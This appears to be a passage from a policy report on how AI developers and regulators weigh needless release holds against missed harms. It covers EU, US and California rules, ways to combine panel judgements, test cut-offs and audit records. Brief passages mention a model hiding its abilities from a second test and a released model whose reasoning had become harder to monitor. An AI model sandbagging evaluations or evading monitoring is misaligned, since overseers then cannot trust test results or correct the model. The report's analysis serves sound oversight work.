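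The phrase "grossly disproportionate" also has critics. Koessler and colleagues cite complaints that the wider principle is vague, encourages harmful risk aversion and holds back innovation. A published number would deal with the vagueness, but a company could still count the same caution twice by multiplying already cautious estimates of harm by 10.

### Elicited preferences

In January 2015 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the Maestro system, an implant that treats obesity by blocking signals in a nerve between the brain and the stomach. In a trial of 233 people, the treated group lost 8.5 percentage points more of their excess weight than the control group, which fell short of the goal of at least 10. An advisory panel still judged that the benefits outweighed the risks, partly because later data suggested that the weight loss lasted. The FDA said it also considered a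 survey it had sponsored, in which some patients were willing to accept the risks of such a device for the weight loss it was likely to produce.

Ho, Gonzalez and colleagues (2015) describe the survey in *Incorporating patient-preference evidence into regulatory decision making*. They gave 540 American adults with obesity a discrete choice experiment on hypothetical devices that differed in weight loss, side effects, risk of death and other features. They used the choices to build a tool that calculates the smallest weight loss for which a patient would accept a given risk. A risk-tolerant patient would accept a 0.01% chance of death to lose about 10% of their body weight for five years, which implies that this patient considers dying about 10,000 times as bad as going without the weight loss.

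The survey seems to have helped Maestro, but we can't tell whether the FDA would have refused approval without it. The case shows that a regulator can measure people's preferences and use them in a real decision without letting them determine the outcome.

The FDA could also approve the device for the people most willing to take the risk, because everyone else could decline the operation. An AI regulator can do something similar only when the danger is to users. If a model might help someone attack a power grid, restricting it to customers who accept that risk doesn't protect the hospital patients who depend on the grid. A survey for AI would therefore have to include the people at risk, and the regulator would have to decide how to combine their answers with users' answers.

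### An optimised error rate

A drug regulator can approve a drug that doesn't work, which is like a missed harm, or reject one that does, which is like a false alarm. The *significance level* of a trial is the probability that a drug with no effect will pass, and by convention it is 2.5% whatever the disease.

In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated what the significance level should be for trials of treatments for 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States. They used data on deaths and disability to estimate the harm from each type of error, then found the trial size and significance level that minimized the expected harm. The best level was between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has few good treatments, and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer, which is less deadly. If their estimates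 of harm are right, the usual 2.5% is about ten times too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lenient for prostate cancer.

A simpler calculation shows how an error rate implies a weight. Suppose a drug has an even chance of working, and a trial of fixed size would detect a working drug 90% of the time at the 2.5% significance level. If the trial's results follow a normal distribution, each significance level is best for only one ratio of the harm from approving a drug that doesn't work to the harm from rejecting one that does.

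| Significance level | Chance that a working drug passes | Ratio of costs for which this level is best |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 84% | Approving a useless drug is 8 times as bad as rejecting a working one |
| 2.5% | 90% | Approving a useless drug is 3 times as bad |
| 25% | 99.5% | Rejecting a working drug is 21 times as bad |

A regulator that uses 2.5% for every disease is therefore still making a value judgement. In trials like this one, it treats approving a useless drug as three times as bad as rejecting a working one, even when patients have no alternative.

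A regulator can use people's stated preferences to decide how much weight to give each kind of error. In *Patient-centered clinical trials* (2018), Chaudhuri, Ho and colleagues, some of them from the FDA, used patients' preferences about weight-loss devices to choose significance levels. The best level was above 5% for devices likely to be effective and low in risk, and below 5% for riskier devices likely to do less good. No drug regulator appears to set its error rates this way routinely.

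An AI regulator could similarly publish the share of dangerous models that a test may miss, with a different figure for each type of harm. But the best figure depends on the base rate. The earlier test has three settings, which catch 80%, 90% or 95% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 8%, 20% or 40% of acceptable ones. At R = 50 and a base rate of 5%, the middle setting is best, so the regulator should allow a test to miss 10% of dangerous models. If the base rate is 1%, moving from the strict setting to the middle one adds 119 false alarms for each extra dangerous model caught, so the strict setting is better and the permitted miss rate should be 20%. Drug regulators know from experience roughly how often drugs work, but AI regulators have no comparable record, so it would be safer for them to publish R and recalculate the permitted miss rate as tests and base rates change.

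### The EU Code of Practice

As of late 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States uses any of these forms to decide AI releases. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, the large-scale risks those models pose. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake produced its safety chapter.

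The Code lets developers choose the limit. Under Measure 4.1, they must describe and justify "how they will determine whether the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable". For each risk, they must normally define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They may add other metrics, such as risk estimates. They must judge each risk and the overall risk, and under Measure 4.2 they may proceed only if all of these are acceptable. For signatories, one unacceptable risk therefore appears to be enough to block a model.

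Measure 4.1 also requires the safety margin described earlier, but the only guidance on its size is that it must "be appropriate for the systemic risk". Suppose two developers each accept at most a 2% chance of danger. One applies a twofold margin and acts at 1%, while the other applies a tenfold margin and acts at 0.2%. If their estimates are accurate, their thresholds imply R values of 99 and 499. If their estimates are too low by factors of two and ten respectively, both thresholds imply an R of 49. The European AI Office, which enforces these rules, can't tell which case applies unless developers say how much of the margin corrects for likely errors and how much is extra caution.

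Developers must estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but they can use a rating such as "moderate" instead of a number. They must also explain in a report to the AI Office why the risks are acceptable, what margin they used, and what would make the justification fail. The report could easily include an R, though the Code doesn't require one.

Little of the Code addresses the losses caused by false alarms. One of its recitals, which help with interpretation, encourages methods that reduce biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". Other recitals refer to proportionality and the precautionary principle. The recitals show that both errors matter, but two developers could follow all of them while using values of R that differ by a factor of 100.

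The government's part in the decision is optional as well. A developer must describe whether and how input from governments and other outsiders affects its decision to proceed, but it could comply by reporting that there is no such input. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published by the European Commission in October 2026, explains how companies should divide risk oversight, ownership, support and assurance among their staff. These roles would at least let the AI Office ask a particular person to defend the company's decision.

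### The AI Office on competitors' models

The AI Office gave its clearest guidance on acceptable risk at a meeting with the Code's signatories on 17 July 2026. The subject was marginal-risk clauses, like those on competitors' models in OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 frameworks. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* calls measuring marginal risk sensible in general, but treats comparison with competitors as a newer, separate practice.

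According to the AI Office's record of the meeting, as summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), developers could invoke such clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with appropriate evidence and procedural safeguards. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* gives the same account. The German trade site Digital Magazin adds that a developer must name the competing model it relies on, and that the AI Office can reject the evidence. These details appear in neither of the other accounts, so they may not be official requirements.

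This position limits how often a developer may discount R because of a competitor, but not how large the discount may be. A developer in "exceptional circumstances" could still claim that 98% of the harm would happen anyway, which in the earlier example reduces R from 50 to 1. The AI Office could ask the developer to give a range for this share and evidence that the competing model is already available.

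The Code itself contains a much broader exemption based on other models. A developer need not protect a model's weights from theft under Commitment 6 if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This exemption is easier to defend, because a thief would gain little from stealing a weaker model and nobody can withdraw the stronger one. But a model that is weaker overall could be better at one dangerous task, so the comparison should cover each relevant capability.

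### US release reviews in 2026

In 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that gave American officials a more direct part in AI releases. It created a voluntary framework under which developers can offer "covered frontier models" to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, Nair (2026) reported for Reuters. The 30-day maximum limits how long a needless review can delay a release, but it doesn't indicate how likely or severe a harm must be before officials ask for a longer delay.

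The government soon went beyond early access. In June it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable and Mythos models because of national security risks, then lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later. That month OpenAI also delayed the public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It gave a small group of vetted partners access to the model and shared their details with the authorities. Nair cites an Axios source who said the Commerce Department approved a broad launch in July after further government testing.

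Officials don't appear to have published a weight, a limit or a probability of danger in either case. A source told Axios that the government intervened over GPT-5.6 because of its "Mythos-like" capability, a phrase that doesn't indicate how likely an attack was or how bad it would be.

If officials published their probabilities, we could use two decisions about the same model to set bounds on the government's R. Suppose they thought GPT-5.6 had a 4% chance of being dangerous before the extra tests and a 0.2% chance afterwards. Delaying it for the tests would imply that they considered a missed harm at least 24 times as bad as a needless delay, and clearing it afterwards would imply that they considered a missed harm at most 499 times as bad as another delay of the same length. Without the probabilities, we can't tell whether the government was stricter with Anthropic or thought its models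 were more dangerous.

The length of the delay matters too. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6* (2026), argues that the first few weeks of a review do little harm, because developers need that time for other preparations anyway. Delays of several months could use up much of the roughly nine-month lead he thinks American developers have over Chinese ones. If he is right, a false alarm should count for more when it causes a longer delay. A small chance of danger would justify a two-week review, but a six-month hold would need much stronger evidence.

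He also points out that a review slows a model's release but not the developer's work on the next one. This means that a false alarm harms the developer less, but also that a review offers little protection against harm from models the company is already using internally.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The report says the law has already inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois.

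SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A risk need only be "foreseeable and material" to count, and the developer chooses the thresholds in its framework. The law sets a severity but no probability, so R can't be derived from it. The definition also shouldn't be read as valuing each casualty at $20 million ($1 billion divided by 50), because legislators needed a boundary for which risks to cover and were probably not valuing lives.

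The maximum penalty is also only $1 million per violation, while a month's delay costs the developer $40 million in the ledger, so a fine alone would give that developer little reason to wait. The law may have more effect through publicity, or by giving courts and later legislators a record of what each company promised.

Singer and his colleagues defend starting with disclosure because AI changes so fast that early rules may be bad ones, while waiting for evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. This is a reasonable argument for letting companies choose their tests and safeguards, which they know best, but a weaker one for letting them choose R. More evidence about what models can do will improve estimates of p, but it won't settle R.

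### Making developers disclose their value judgements

Martino Lena proposes that the EU's AI Office use disclosure more systematically. The Office would keep a public list of the points in a model's life, from identifying risks to monitoring the model after release, at which a developer must make a value judgement. Developers would report what they decided at each point and the principles behind it. The Office would not prescribe these decisions, but it could compare developers, ask why one often differs from the rest, and challenge particular choices. Lena wants this in the next revision of the Code.

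She gives three examples of such choices. OpenAI scored refusals by GPT-6 Astra as successes. It also released Astra although the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and relied mainly on the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to behave as intended. Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release. Better measurement alone could not have settled the last two choices, because someone had to decide how much monitoring was enough, or whether outside testing was worth whatever Anthropic would have lost by allowing it.

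Under the proposal, the AI Office could write a first version from public documents. Since August 2026 it has also had the power to demand documentation, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. It would not have to choose an R before learning how developers make these decisions.

Martino Lena may understate how much the current Code covers. Developers must already tell the AI Office how they scored their evaluations and what limitations their safeguards have. The Office may therefore receive much of the relevant information, but mixed in with technical detail and not labeled as a choice between false alarms and missed harms. A common list would make this information easier to find and compare.

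A larger problem is that a developer could disclose every choice without revealing how it weighs false alarms against missed harms, as OpenAI did when it called its scoring of refusals conservative. Companies would also learn which phrases satisfied the AI Office, and after a year or two most entries might look alike.

Asking for numbers would make this harder. For each choice on the list, a developer could report the result it got, the result under the main alternative, and whether the difference changed the release decision. For a test with several settings, it could report the extra false alarms for each additional dangerous model caught. If a developer used the middle setting in the earlier example, these figures would again put R between 23 and 76. If another developer's range was 4 to 19 for the same kind of harm, the Office could ask about that specific disagreement.

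Most choices on the list won't produce such a range. For instance, nobody can easily calculate the R implied by Anthropic's decision about outside testing. Requiring numbers for every choice would mostly produce invented ones, so developers should report numbers for choices that alter a threshold or a test result and give written reasons for the rest.

### Case-by-case judgement or published criteria

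Deciding each case separately lets officials respond to a danger that no rule anticipated, as they may have done with Anthropic's models. They can also consider whether customers have a substitute, and take account of safeguards developed after the rules were written. Companies also can't adjust their estimates to fall just below a limit they don't know.

Critics usually complain that such decisions are opaque and easy to politicise. Mowshowitz objects to the 2026 reviews on these grounds. He prefers them to no oversight, but he wants formal procedures. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the government that approving access customer by customer was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement. Both objections are plausible, but OpenAI had an obvious interest in a faster launch.

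Inconsistent decisions do harm even when officials are honest. Suppose officials hold back a model with a 1% chance of being dangerous and release another with a 3% chance, and both models would do similar harm and have similar benefits. On average, these decisions produce 0.03 missed harms and 0.99 false alarms. Releasing the first model and holding back the second would have produced 0.01 and 0.97. Both numbers are lower, so the original decisions were worse whatever the value of R. A published p* prevents this kind of mistake, as long as officials estimate the probabilities the same way each time.

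Secrecy is a better argument for discretion, but it only justifies hiding the evidence for p, the chance that a model is dangerous. Koessler and colleagues note that governments have intelligence about attackers and about society's weak points, while companies know what their models can do. Officials may be unable to explain why they think a model is dangerous without helping an attacker. R contains no intelligence, so this is no reason to keep it secret. A government could announce that it holds back models with more than a 2% chance of being dangerous, and still refuse to explain how it reached 5% for a particular one. An independent reviewer with a security clearance could check the estimate.

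Officials may not yet know what R should be, but British safety law suggests a way to start. A judge introduced "gross disproportion" in a single case, and regulators attached numbers to it decades later. AI regulators could also start without a fixed R by recording, for every hold and clearance, the probability of danger they assumed and the length of the delay. After a few dozen decisions, they could see the range of R they had been using and publish it as a default. They could still depart from the default in unusual cases, but they should write down their reasons before they know how the release turned out.

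## Setting one threshold when the weights disagree

A regulator that asks several people for the cost ratio R will usually get different answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a similar disagreement over which AI systems should trigger an audit, where some people may be more willing to tolerate needless audits and others to tolerate missed dangers. Suppose the five members of the earlier panel keep their first answers of 5, 20, 50, 200 and 1,000. The developer can apply only one threshold to a model, so somebody has to combine the answers or find a decision that does not depend on them.

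### Four ways to combine five answers

| Rule | Combined R | Cut-off probability p* | Model that passed the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of R | 255 | 0.39% | Hold |
| Geometric mean of R (the fifth root of the product) | 63 | 1.6% | Release |
| Median | 50 | 2.0% | Release |
| Mean of the five cut-offs | 20 | 4.8% | Release |

The last column uses the earlier test, which leaves a model that passes it with a 0.65% chance of being dangerous.

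The arithmetic mean adds up the members' losses, counting a needless hold as an equal loss for everyone. It gives more weight to the members most worried about missed harms, and the member with an R of 1,000 accounts for 78% of the total. This makes sense if the members agree how bad a needless hold is and differ only about dangerous releases. If they agree about dangerous releases instead, the analyst should average their losses from a needless hold, which gives an R of 18. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) makes the general point that an average means little when the choice of scale is arbitrary.

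The geometric mean gives the same answer whether the weights are expressed in false alarms or in missed harms. Bozóki and Csató (2026), in *Theoretical properties of the eigenvector method*, report that no other mean in a broad family has this property and also doubles when everyone's ratio doubles. The geometric mean also treats the gap between 5 and 50 as equal to the gap between 50 and 500, so neither the panelists with the lowest ratios nor those with the highest have an advantage.

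Averaging the cut-offs gives each member the same total weight to divide between the two errors. It favours the members least worried about missed harms, because their cut-offs are the highest. The member with an R of 5 supplies 69% of the sum. An analyst could use this rule without noticing by averaging the probabilities from an indifference survey.

The median comes from the same person whether the analyst ranks ratios or cut-offs. Dietrich and List point out that it is the only value that a majority thinks is not too high and a majority thinks is not too low. If the only options are release and hold, using the median is the same as taking a majority vote on each model. But the median ignores how strongly the minority feels, so it would still be 50 if the two most cautious members had answered 51.

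### How one answer can move the result

| Rule | p* from the real answers | p* if the highest answer were 100,000 | p* if the lowest answer were 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of R | 0.39% | 0.005% | 0.39% |
| Geometric mean of R | 1.6% | 0.63% | 3.3% |
| Median | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Mean of the five cut-offs | 4.8% | 4.8% | 19.6% |

One exaggerated answer can reverse the decision under two of these rules. With the geometric mean, the developer would hold a model that passed the test if the top answer were 100,000. With the mean of the cut-offs, it could release models that failed, which have a 19.1% chance of being dangerous, if the bottom answer were 0.1. Smaller exaggerations can also shift the result. The member with an R of 1,000 could raise the arithmetic mean to exactly 1,000 by claiming 4,725. Dietrich and List show that the median gives nobody a reason to exaggerate,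 provided each person only wants the result to be close to their own view.

The median can give inconsistent results when the panel judges several quantities that depend on one another. Suppose three people estimate both costs separately:

| Member | Cost of a dangerous release | Cost of a needless hold | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 billion | $5 million | 200 |
| B | $20 billion | $100 million | 200 |
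| C | $5 billion | $200 million | 25 |
| **Median** | **$5 billion** | **$100 million** | **200** |

Dividing one median cost by the other gives an R of 50, but the median R is 200. A model that passed the test would be released under the first figure but not the second. Dietrich and List prove that no rule meeting six reasonable conditions can avoid such conflicts in general. The geometric mean avoids this one because it gives an R of 100 either way, but panel members can shift it by exaggerating their estimates. A panel that uses the median should therefore commit beforehand to taking the median of R itself.

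The wisdom of crowds is a better argument for combining people's probabilities than for combining their values. In 1907 Francis Galton found that the median of about 800 guesses at the weight of an ox was 1,207 pounds, close to the true weight of 1,198. Whether a model is dangerous also has a correct answer. But if people disagree about R because they value things differently, there may be no correct figure for a larger panel to approach.

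The median is still the best default for R, because it is hard to manipulate and a majority can accept it. A regulator that wants to protect a cautious minority could use the second-highest of the five answers instead. R would then be 200, and only one member would think it too low. This rule resists exaggeration just as well, but the regulator has to choose it before seeing the answers.

If some members prefer to give a range, the analyst can take the median of the lower ends and the median of the upper ends. *The Limits of Tolerance* (2025) also describes this method as resistant to strategic answers. For example, if the ranges are 3–8, 10–40, 30–80, 100–400 and 500–2,000, the panel's range is 30–80, and p* is between 1.2% and 3.2%.

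### Arguing only about the answers that matter

The panel may not need a combined R. Following the test has the lowest expected loss for any R between 4.2 and 152, so the members with ratios of 5, 20 and 50 would all follow it. The other two would hold every model. All five would hold a model that failed, so they disagree only about models that pass, and they only have to settle whether R is above 152.

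The discussion can then focus on the two members above that figure. They may have counted a harm the others left out, they may distrust the test, or they may be assuming a different base rate. If 3% of models were dangerous instead of 5%, the upper limit would rise from 152 to 259, and the member with an R of 200 would follow the test. The member with an R of 1,000 would do so only if the base rate were below 0.8%.

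The analyst should also report which members have an R close to a limit. At a base rate of 4%, the lower limit would rise to 5.3, so the member with an R of 5 would release even models that failed.

Medical researchers use a similar method. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) recommend a test if it does the most good across the whole range of reasonable preferences. In their hypothetical example, a doctor decides which men need a prostate biopsy. Using a prediction model to decide is better than biopsying every man, unless the doctor would act on a risk below 2% or 3%. Vickers and colleagues consider so low a threshold hard to justify, since a biopsy is painful and can cause a serious infection.

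An AI panel can't dismiss extreme answers so easily, because it has no comparable experience of either error. It should at least decide which ratios count as reasonable before it sees the results. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of how to allocate donated kidneys, set a precedent by reporting results for seven cost ratios, from 0.1 to 9, that the researchers had chosen in advance.

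Lombardo and colleagues instead suggest averaging a test's performance over all the plausible weights. This suits a single analyst who is unsure about R, but it hides disagreement within a panel, because the test with the best average could perform badly under the most cautious members' weights.

### Minimax regret and restricted release

*Regret* is how much worse an option is than the best one available. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. People usually apply it when they are unsure about the facts, but *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) describes its use when the preferences are uncertain.

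The table applies this method to a model that passed the test. It includes the option, described earlier, of restricting access to a vetted group, which incurs 20% of the loss from each type of error. Regret is measured in units of the loss from one false alarm.

| Member's R | Full release | Restricted release | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.73 |
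| 200 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 5.54 | 0.51 | 0 |
| **Largest regret** | **5.54** | **0.51** | **0.96** |

Restricted release has the smallest maximum regret. It would also win a vote against full release by 3–2 and against a hold by 4–1.

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that people sometimes confuse minimax regret with planning for the worst outcome. The two rules lead to different decisions here. At an R of 1,000, the worst-case loss is 1.51 for restricted release and 0.99 for a hold, so a panel that considered only worst-case loss would hold the model. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) explains that regret can be the better measure because some losses are high whatever the planner does, and these should not influence the choice.

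Minimax regret shares two faults with the arithmetic mean. If losses are measured in units of one dangerous release, full release has the smallest maximum regret, so the table is fair only if members agree about how bad a needless hold is. The most extreme member also has too much influence, and could change the result from restricted release to a hold by claiming an R of 1,400 instead of 1,000. The rule is therefore better used to help members find a compromise than to impose one on them.

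Restricted release is a good response to disagreement when most members would rank it first or second and the vetting works. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) gives a method for finding options that every party would accept, using only their yes-or-no answers. These can be mixtures, such as sending 90% of traffic to a capable but riskier model and the rest to a more robust one. Mixing may reduce accidents, but it does little to stop attackers, who can try again. Even if only 10% of requests went to the riskier model, an attacker who sent 20 would have an 88% chance of reaching it.

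### When to test again

More testing is worthwhile when a likely result would bring the members closer to agreement. Suppose a model that passed the first test takes a second, equally accurate test whose errors are independent of the first's. If the model passes again, its chance of being dangerous falls from 0.65% to 0.08%, below even the most cautious member's cut-off of 0.10%. All five members would then prefer full release to a hold. If restricted release were also an option, four would choose full release and one would choose restricted release.

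About 80% of the models that passed the first test would pass the second. For the median member, the second test avoids an average of 0.13 false alarms per model compared with leaving access restricted, which is worth about $13 million in the ledger, or four days of needless delay. The developer could run the test while the vetted group used the model, so the delay might cost little.

Independence is a strong assumption, because a model that hid its abilities from the first test might hide them from the second. Running more of the same prompts may not help. Kaur calculates how much evidence a clean result must provide for a given R and base rate. If a regulator has an R of 100 and starts out thinking the model is as likely to be dangerous as not, a clean result must be 100 times less probable from a dangerous model than from an acceptable one. If a dangerous model produces harmful output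 on 1 prompt in 100, and an acceptable one does so half as often, the test needs 915 prompts. If both rates are a hundred times lower, it needs about 92,000.

The calculation applies only if the test produces no harmful answers. An acceptable model at the higher of these rates would have only about a 1% chance of completing 915 prompts without a harmful answer, so nearly every such model would fail. The developer would do better with a test that distinguishes acceptable models from unacceptable ones more clearly, such as repeated attempts by skilled attackers.

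### Turning the cut-off into a test score

Testers need a score at which to flag a model. Suppose that on a new test of weapons knowledge, acceptable models average 50 out of 100 and dangerous ones average 70. Scores in each group are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 10. A score of 60 is then equally likely from either group, and each 5-point increase multiplies the likelihood ratio of dangerous to acceptable by about 2.7.

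With an R of 50 and a base rate of 5%, the best cut-off is the score with a likelihood ratio of 0.38, as in the earlier calculation. On this test that score is 55.2 points. This cut-off flags 93% of dangerous models and 30% of acceptable ones. Other assumptions give different scores:

| | Base rate of 1% | Base rate of 5% | Base rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 20 | 68.0 | 59.7 | 56.0 |
| R = 50 | 63.4 | 55.2 | 51.4 |
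| R = 255 | 55.3 | 47.0 | 43.3 |

An R of 50 with a base rate of 5% gives almost the same score as an R of 255 with a base rate of 1%, so a developer that publishes only the score has not disclosed how it weighs the errors. Stelling and colleagues quote one company that would deploy a system only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Without a base rate and the test's error rates, nobody can calculate the R behind that limit.

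Testers who avoid choosing an R still end up with one. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) examines a popular medical rule that picks the cut-off with the highest sum of the share of sick people detected and the share of healthy people cleared. In this example, the rule would choose 60 whatever share of models is dangerous. That cut-off is best for an R of 19 if 5% of models are dangerous and for an R of 99 if 1% are.

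The best cut-off also depends on how well the test works. If dangerous models hold back and average only 65, a cut-off of 55.2 catches 84% of them instead of 93%, and the best cut-off falls to 51. The developer should record the average and spread it assumed for each group, and how many models those figures came from.

### Caution counted twice

Several people can each add a little caution without knowing what the others have done. Suppose the panel chooses an R of 50, and three members of staff then try to be careful:

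| Who | Precaution | R in effect |
|---|---|---|
| Panel | None beyond its choice of R | 50 |
| Tester | Scores refusals as correct answers, which adds 5 points | 140 |
| Analyst | Uses a base rate of 10% although the best estimate is 5% | 290 |
| Release committee | Holds models above a 1% chance of danger, not 2% | 570 |

The developer now holds any model with a true score above 43, so it flags 76% of acceptable models instead of 30%. Under the panel's own R, the expected loss is almost 60% higher than if everyone had used their best estimates. R is now in effect 570, though nobody chose that value and anyone reading the panel's report would think it was still 50.

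Some adjustments legitimately correct the probability, such as adding 5 points because past tests understated models' abilities by about that much. The test is whether the person would make the same adjustment if both errors were equally bad. If not, the adjustment reflects caution about missed harms, which R already includes.

### Weights chosen after the results

Someone who chooses the rule after the test can often determine the decision. For the model that passed, a developer who wanted to release it could pick any of three rules from the first table, and an official who wanted to block it could pick the arithmetic mean. Both could give respectable arguments for their choice.

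According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, risk management standards already ask organisations to set criteria for acceptable risk during planning and compare the results with them later. Kaur recommends that developers register in advance the harms they will test for, the harm rates they want to detect, their sampling plan and their decision criteria. For a release decision, developers should also register the rule for combining answers, the base rate, the treatment of refusals and R. They should give an auditor or regulator a dated copy before testing starts.

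People sometimes learn something relevant after the test, for example that a hold would interrupt vaccine research. They can then calculate the decision under the old R and the new one, and publish both results. If the decisions differ, the new R should normally apply from the next model onwards, and anyone who wants to use it sooner should have to persuade someone with no stake in the launch.

### One ratio for unlike harms

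A single R can be too low for one harm and too high for another. Suppose the panel would choose 500 for biological weapons and 20 for fraud, but the developer uses 100 for both. The developer will release a model with a 0.5% chance of being dangerous in biology, although the panel's cut-off is 0.2%. It will also hold a model with a 3% chance of being dangerous for fraud, although the panel's cut-off is 4.8%.

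A developer with a separate ratio for each risk still has to make one decision about the whole model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* mentions weighted sums as a simple way to combine risks. When the probabilities are small, the developer can multiply each one by its R, add the results and hold the model if the total is above about 1. For instance, a 0.1% chance of danger in biology at an R of 500 contributes 0.5, and a 1.2% chance in cybersecurity at an R of 50 contributes 0.6. The total is 1.1, so the developer should hold the model even though each risk is below its own cut-off.

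The sum would be too low if the harms made each other worse. For example, a cyberattack on hospitals during an epidemic could kill more people than the two events would separately.

### A record that an auditor could check

The developer should publish the range of answers and members' reasons for disagreeing with the decision. Without the range, a combined R of 50 looks like a consensus even when the answers ran from 5 to 1,000. If something goes wrong later, the published dissent also shows which objections the developer knew about.

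One named person should be responsible for the decision. That person needs the authority to stop a release, and their pay should not depend on the launch date.

The record should also list events that trigger a review, because the developer will be tempted to explain away bad news once customers rely on the model. Reviews are most useful while the developer can still withdraw access. The record should cover internal use too. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that outsiders know far less about how developers decide on internal use than on external release, and the most advanced models are often used internally first.

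An auditor could use the following record to recalculate the cut-offs, check that the weights were set before the results came in, and look for caution added outside R. The entries continue the hypothetical example.

| Entry | What the developer records |
|---|---|
| Model and options | Model X, sold through paid access. Options: full release, restricted release, or a one-month hold |
| Errors compared | A needless one-month hold, and a dangerous release that leads on average to 100 deaths and $4 billion of damage |
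| Weights, fixed on 1 March | Answers of 5, 20, 50, 200 and 1,000. Median rule, so R = 50 |
| Base rate, fixed on 1 March | 5%, with a plausible range of 2% to 10% and the reasons for it |
| Test | Flags 90% of dangerous models and clears 80% of acceptable ones. Number of models behind each figure |
| Result, 20 March | Passed. The chance of danger is 0.65%, or 0.25% to 1.4% across the range of base rates |
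| Adjustments | None. Any future entry gives its size and says whether it corrects an error or adds caution |
| Decision, 2 April | Restricted release, which costs least for any R between 38 and 608. Full release would cost less at R = 50 if the base rate were below 3.8% |
| Dissent | Two members preferred full release and one preferred a hold. Reasons attached |
| Accountable person | Name, post and financial interests |
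| Internal use | Who inside the company can use the model, for what, and under which safeguards |
| Review triggers | The second test's result; an attack traced to the model; a new technique that raises test scores by 5 points; a plan to publish the weights; or twelve months without a review |
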